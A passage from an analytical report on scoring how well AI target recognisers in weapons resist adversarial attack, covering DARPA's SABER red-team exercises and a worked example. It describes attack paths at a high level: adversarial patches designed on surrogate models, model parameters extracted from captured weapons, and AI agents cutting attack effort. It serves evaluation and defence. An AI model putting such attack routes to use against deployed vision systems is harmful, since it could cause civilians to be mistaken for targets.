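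The study concluded that attacks designed to hide objects threaten military systems less than academic research suggests, partly because they require so much knowledge. The classifier experiment gives little support for the point about knowledge, but the Jeep trial gives better support for doubting that patches work from a distance. The study left out decoys, which make a system detect targets that aren't there, although an enemy might use them to waste weapons.

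It also left out attacks through the computer network. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that, for someone who already has network access, attacking the software around a model is often more practical than designing adversarial inputs. The score would have to include the effort of getting that access.

### SABER: measuring an attack team

A programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA covers some of these gaps. Its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes two exercises in which a team attacks existing military systems. In one, the team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle, and in the other, it tries to make drones fail their missions. The team can use physical objects, adversarial patterns, hacking and electronic warfare, as long as the effect comes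 through the AI. It can hack in to steal the model's parameters, for example, but can't hack the steering directly.

In DARPA's SABER exercises, the attackers start without passwords or parameters. According to the agency's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), the exercises will compare several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", and vary how stealthy the attack must be. Computing power has no fixed limit, but it counts towards the cost. Each exercise has four experiments, each a week long, over nine months, so the attackers can learn from one to the next, as an enemy would in a campaign.

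DARPA measures the team's effectiveness as

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P·P + θ_T·T + θ_C·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled from 0 to 1. The weights θ add up to one and reflect the exercise's priorities. The target is a 40% increase over the first experiment.

This formula includes effort, like attack potential, but mixes it with success. Suppose an attack halves a vehicle's speed and takes half the maximum time and cost. With equal weights, ARTE is 1/0.5 = 2. A team that does nothing has P = 1 and no time or cost, so its ARTE is 1/(1/3) = 3, which is better. An attack beats doing nothing only if

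θ_P(1 − P) > θ_T·T + θ_C·C

With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, the same attack still gets 2, but doing nothing gets only 1.25. DARPA can avoid the problem by choosing suitable weights, and it plans to set the scaling of time and cost after the first experiment. But the weights may differ between exercises, in which case the vehicle's scores couldn't be compared with the drone's. The team could also reach its 40% target by making the same attack cheaper, without doing more damage.

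A weapon's buyer would learn more from the separate values of P, T and C at each level of access, but may never see them. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and DARPA reviews anything they want to publish. No results seem to be public as of December 2026. Bids were due in May 2025 and the programme lasts 24 months, so it can't finish before mid-2027. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes the operational security risks of AI in battlefield systems as largely unknown.

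### What current test rules ask

The 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, requires testing to show that a weapon works as intended against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". That wording covers patches and decoys as well as jamming. But the directive doesn't specify how much time, skill or equipment the adversary has, so two test teams could assume very different adversaries and both comply.

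The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936, also makes project teams responsible for the security of their AI systems. It leaves the details of a test to the people who run it.

Advice on how to test is more specific. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, recommends that testers attack the AI component itself in addition to running the usual cybersecurity tests. Smith and colleagues, the Sandia testers, choose which attacks to try first based on the assumed adversary's access. Both approaches would produce evidence that an evaluator could score.

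The closest thing to a rating in US practice seems to be the four adversary tiers in the Joint Staff's guidance on cyber survivability, which run from nascent to advanced and help programmes decide how much protection a system needs. Like the Defense Science Board's tiers, they describe an adversary's general capability, not the effort a particular attack takes. A programme office could use a tier to choose the adversary for a claim about a target recogniser, but it would still have to translate the tier into months, skills, captured weapons and equipment before a laboratory could test the claim.

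## What would a rated claim about a learned target recogniser say?

Suppose a company makes a target recogniser for a small flying weapon and asks a laboratory to rate how well it resists attack. The points come from the general method's table, but the recogniser, the attacks and the trials are invented, so their scores are illustrative.

### The claim

The target of evaluation is the recogniser's software and its trained parameters, excluding the camera and the part of the weapon that decides whether to strike. The company states one security requirement, that material an adversary places on or near a civilian vehicle must not make the recogniser label that vehicle as a target.

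An enemy could have good reasons to try this. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law, gives a fictional example in the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024). An occupying army's sentry guns shoot villagers carrying toy turtles, because its enemy has given the toys a pattern that the guns recognise as a rifle. Public outrage forces the occupier to withdraw the guns. Researchers at MIT had already made a turtle that Google's image classifier labelled as a rifle.

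The requirement has to specify what counts as a wrong label. The closest published experiment is in *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), where Shapira, Bitton and colleagues designed a patch for a car's bonnet that makes a detector label the car as a bus. Sometimes the detector reported both a car and a bus in the same place, and they counted these double labels separately. A patch designed on one version of the YOLO detector, YOLOv5s, switched the label of only 10.4% of cars when tested on another, YOLOv4, but 43.0% of the cars got both labels. A random pattern switched 3.2% and produced no double labels.

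If a weapon strikes anything labelled as a target, it will strike a mislabelled vehicle even if the recogniser also gives that vehicle the correct label. The company's requirement therefore counts double labels as failures.

The company also describes the operational environment. The recogniser works in daylight, on vehicles at least 60 pixels long in the image and at least three-quarters visible. Nobody checks the label before the weapon acts. The enemy may capture and keep up to nine weapons, but can't tamper with the training data or the software at the factory, an assumption that other parts of the evaluation would have to check.

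The company claims AVA_VAN.3, so any successful attack must score at least 14. A higher claim would be hard to get under a scheme like the EU's. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) allows AVA_VAN.4 and 5 for a product type it doesn't list only in exceptional cases, where a national authority approves an evaluation method written for that product.

### Three ways to attack it

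The laboratory considers three paths. In path A, the attacker designs a patch on a public surrogate model. In path B, he extracts the real model from a captured weapon and designs the patch on that. In path C, someone else reuses the patch from path B after it becomes public.

| Path (illustrative scores) | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Total | Highest level the recogniser can still meet |
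|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, proficient attacker | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 (Basic) | None |
| A, expert | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (Enhanced-Basic) | AVA_VAN.2 |
| B, access unlimited | 7 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 19 (Moderate) | AVA_VAN.3 |
| B, access difficult | 7 | 8 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 29 (Beyond High) | AVA_VAN.5 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 (Basic) | None |

Path A takes a month, a graphics card and a printer. The attacker never touches the weapon, so he scores no points for access. He only needs to be proficient if published code is enough, but he needs to be an expert if he has to invent a way around the recogniser's defences. Either way, the recogniser fails AVA_VAN.3 if the patch works.

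An adversarial patch might work on a detector the attacker doesn't have. Shapira and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows only that the detector is one of several common ones, and who has a few minutes of video from a similar camera. Patches designed on a single detector switched between 10% and 48% of labels on detectors not used in the design. A patch designed on three YOLO versions together switched 57% on Faster R-CNN, a different kind of detector. All these tests were digital. The physical trial tested the patch only on the model it was designed for, so the work doesn't show how well a printed patch transfers.

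An evaluator could also argue for scoring path A at 14, which would let the recogniser pass, but 10 is the better score. The argument could draw on an example from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), in which an expert modifies an attack tool from the Internet and succeeds within two weeks. IPA rates the modified tool as specialised equipment, for a total of 12. Rating the tool on path A the same way would add 4 points. But the expert on path A spends most of his month modifying the tool, and for smartcards, ENISA has evaluators count such software either as equipment or as time and expertise, not both.

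Path B takes two months and two kinds of expert, because reading a protected memory chip and designing a patch are strictly different fields. The attacker needs a bench for the chip, which is specialised equipment. He scores nothing for knowledge because he takes the parameters from the weapon, not from the company. His advantage over the attacker on path A is that he can check every design on the extracted model before he prints it. Kwik points out that an enemy usually can't see which label his pattern produces.

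Access makes the biggest difference to the score. Unlimited access is the better rating, because nobody will interrupt the enemy in his own workshop, and it gives path B a score of 19. The attacker needs the weapon for more than a month, so a literal reading of the table's time limits would rate access as difficult. That would add 10 points, and the recogniser would then meet even AVA_VAN.5.

That rating also assumes that the enemy can get captured weapons without effort. If the enemy has to work for each one, an evaluator could rate access as "easy", which adds a point and brings the total to 20, enough for AVA_VAN.4. If reading the memory usually destroys the chip and the enemy has only one weapon, the Common Criteria rating for opportunity is "none", and path B is ruled out. The claim therefore has to include the number of weapons the enemy may capture.

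IPA tells evaluators to score every scenario that exploits a weakness, since an expert with secret information may be quicker than one without. Here, an attack using parameters leaked from the company would be another scenario. If it takes a proficient attacker a month, it scores 4 + 3 + 11 = 18, which is one point less than path B but in the same band.

Path C is possible only after someone has completed path B and published the pattern. A proficient person can then print it, fit it to a vehicle and check the result within a week. Patterns can also work on vehicles they were not designed for. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that camouflage designed for an SUV also worked on a sports car and a minibus.

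When the laboratory does its work, no pattern is public, so path C doesn't affect the verdict. Its score of 4 is a forecast of what the rating will become. The smartcard rules would include this second stage from the start:

- Developing the attack scores 5 for time, 7 for multiple experts and 3 for specialised equipment, 15 in all.
- Repeating it scores 4 for time, 2 for a proficient person and 2 for standard equipment, which adds 8. The total of 23 is enough for AVA_VAN.3, which starts at 21 under those rules.
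- If a layman can print and hang the pattern within a day, repeating it adds only 5. The total is then 20, and the recogniser fails AVA_VAN.3.

A published pattern works on every weapon with the same model, so it is reasonable to give few points for repeating the attack.

### How much the score of path B can change

The table changes the assumptions behind path B. The sums give the points in the usual order of time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment.

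| Assumption (illustrative) | Sum | Total | Highest level the recogniser can still meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 7 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 19 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Captured weapons take some effort to get | 7 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 20 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| The work takes three months | 10 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 22 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Two steps need clearly different specialised benches | 7 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 7 | 22 | AVA_VAN.4 |
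| AI help cuts the time to a month | 4 + 8 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 16 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| AI help lets a proficient person replace the experts | 7 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 14 | AVA_VAN.3 |
| AI help does both | 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 11 | AVA_VAN.2 |
| AI help does both, and the bench is cheap enough to be standard | 4 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 7 | None |

The recogniser passes at AVA_VAN.3 if AI agents save the attacker only time or only skill, but fails if they save both. There is better evidence that agents save skill in beating the defences than in reading a locked chip. Carlini and colleagues showed that agents can beat published defences in digital tests, but we can't infer from this whether an agent can talk a proficient person through reading the chip.

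The laboratory could find out by giving a proficient person an agent and a weapon and seeing how far he gets. If it doesn't run this test, 11 is the safer score, since any enemy can get an agent.

The last row is also plausible, because an evaluator who went by price might classify the whole bench as standard, as could happen with voltage-glitching equipment.

### When does a patch count as successful?

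These scores matter only for attacks that work, and published success rates for physical attacks are all over the place:

- On two toy cars, the patch by Shapira and colleagues succeeded 95.9% of the time, against 3.7% for a random pattern.
- On a 1:18 scale model, the camouflage in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* succeeded between 66% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of detector.
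- In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022), the physical patches caused no errors at all. The researchers warn that other patches or detectors might give a different result.

Suppose the laboratory tests the patch from path A in 40 field trials. Each trial is one complete approach by the camera, with the vehicle in a new place and under different light. The recogniser labels the civilian vehicle as a target in 12 trials, or 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 45%. The patch from path B succeeds in 34 of 40 trials, or 85%, with an interval of about 71% to 93%.

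The methodology has no threshold for an attack that works 30% of the time, so the verdict depends on which one the laboratory picks:

| Success threshold (illustrative) | Does path A count (7 points)? | Does path B count (19 points)? | Verdict on the claim of AVA_VAN.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | Yes | Fail |
| 30% | Can't tell | Yes | Can't tell |
| 50% | No | Yes | Pass |
| 95% | No | No | Pass, and AVA_VAN.5 would pass too |

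More trials would help with the second row, but they are expensive. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points on either side would take about 320 trials. The laboratory could not determine from any number of trials whether the threshold should be 5% or 50%.

I think the choice should depend on what the enemy is trying to do.

An enemy who wants to hide a tank needs a patch that works nearly every time, so a threshold of 50% might be reasonable for that requirement. An enemy who wants the weapon to hit civilians, as in Kwik's story, needs only one success. If he puts the patch from path A on 20 vehicles and the encounters are independent, the chance that the recogniser labels at least one as a target is 99.9%. With a patch that works only 5% of the time, the chance is still 64%.

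ENISA's smartcard rules support the same conclusion. They account for attacks that succeed only some of the time by counting the devices an attacker has to try. An attack that works 30% of the time takes between three and four tries on average, and using fewer than ten devices adds no points. An attack that works 5% of the time takes 20 tries on average, which adds 1 point for developing the attack and 2 for repeating it. A low success rate therefore raises an attack's rating only slightly, and for this requirement the enemy loses no more than a printed sheet on a failed try.

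A threshold of 5% is therefore defensible here, and the recogniser fails because of path A. The laboratory should also run control trials with an ordinary sheet of the same size.

The company now retrains the recogniser on pictures that include such patches. The laboratory repeats its tests, because the old results apply only to the old parameters. An expert with AI agents adapts the patch from path A to the retrained model's defences, but the patch fails in all 60 trials. By the rule of three, its success rate is below about 5%. The patch from path B still works in 24 of 40 trials, or 60%, so path B now determines the rating.

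### A template for the claim

A buyer who sees only "AVA_VAN.2" learns little of this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that what one team calls a "robustness claim" may differ a lot from what another team means by it. The paper recommends reusable templates for the structured arguments that developers write to show that a system is safe. A template for this claim could look like this:

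| Item | Entry for the retrained recogniser (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Function | This version of the software and parameters does not label a civilian vehicle as a target because of material placed on or near it. A target label counts even if a correct label appears beside it. |
| Environment | Daylight; vehicle at least 60 pixels long and three-quarters visible; no human check; up to nine captured weapons, held indefinitely; no tampering at the factory |
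| Attack families searched | Printed patches designed on public surrogates, including adaptive ones; printed patches designed on the extracted model; ordinary sheets as a control |
| Attack families not searched | Projected light, objects that change the vehicle's shape, interference with the camera |
| Search effort | Three person-months, with AI agents; 160 field trials, 60 of them with ordinary sheets |
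| Success threshold | 5% of encounters |
| Lowest-scoring successful path | Model extracted from a captured weapon, pattern designed with AI help: 11 points, successful in 24 of 40 trials. Without AI help: 19 points |
| Level met | AVA_VAN.2 |
| Expiry | 12 months after the laboratory's report |
| Events that force a new rating | Any change to the parameters or the camera; publication of a working pattern or of the parameters; a new tool or agent that makes extraction easier; evidence that the enemy holds more than nine weapons |

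The company asked for AVA_VAN.3 and gets AVA_VAN.2, with one point to spare. A buyer can see why in the entry for the lowest-scoring path. If he is confident that his enemy can't use AI agents in this way, he can rely on the score of 19 instead. If he thinks the bench is cheap, he should treat the recogniser as open to a Basic attacker.

The three person-months are roughly what ENISA expects for testing a new chip at AVA_VAN.5, once the analysis on paper is complete. Nobody knows whether that is enough for a recogniser, because no laboratory has a record of such evaluations to compare it with.

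The claim expires after twelve months, much sooner than certificates usually do. The European Commission limits certificates to five years, which a national authority can extend. In the example, AI help alone takes path B from 19 points to 11, and the next improvement in agents could take it below 10. Twelve months is a guess at how long the rating will stay roughly right.

Some events in the last row already have counterparts in the EU scheme. The European Commission distinguishes minor changes to a certified product from major ones, which may reduce the assurance and require a new evaluation. Fixing an exploitable weakness, for example, counts as a major change. Annex IV of the regulation, as published on Lexaris, also lets a certificate holder request a new vulnerability assessment to confirm that the product resists current attacks.

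The safest approach is to treat every retraining of a learned component as a major change. Retraining can alter the response to any image, and nobody can tell from the new parameters which responses have changed. This approach could be a serious burden in a war, when a company might want to retrain every few weeks. The company could rerun a fixed set of attacks after each update and leave the full search for the annual rating, but between full searches the claim would cover only those attacks.

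The company also has to notice when a pattern or a better tool appears. The proposal BSI published for the image-recognition table suggests that researchers state the value of each factor in their papers. That would make it easier to tell which new papers threaten an existing rating, though an enemy who finds a pattern in secret won't publish it.

### The random-sample result beside it

The buyer also needs to know how the recogniser performs when nobody is attacking it. Suppose that the company tests the retrained version on 3,000 civilian vehicles, drawn at random from the conditions of use, and it labels none of them as a target. It also finds 900 of 1,000 real targets. The data sheet could then have two entries:

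- Without an adversary: the recogniser labels fewer than 0.1% of civilian vehicles as targets, at 95% confidence, and finds about 90% of real targets.
- With an adversary: the recogniser meets AVA_VAN.2 for the stated function and environment, until the expiry date or an event that forces a new rating.

Combining these into one error rate would require knowing what share of civilian vehicles carry the enemy's pattern. If 1% of them carry the pattern from path B, the recogniser labels about 0.7% of all civilian vehicles as targets. If 20% carry it, the figure is about 12%. The enemy chooses that share, and the points don't help to predict his choice.

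*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise treats robustness as separate from ordinary performance. Improving one can damage the other. Retraining on patched pictures, for example, might make the recogniser more reluctant to label anything a target, so that it finds 80% of real targets instead of 90%. Both entries therefore have to come from the same version of the parameters, and the company has to repeat the random trials whenever it retrains to stop an attack.
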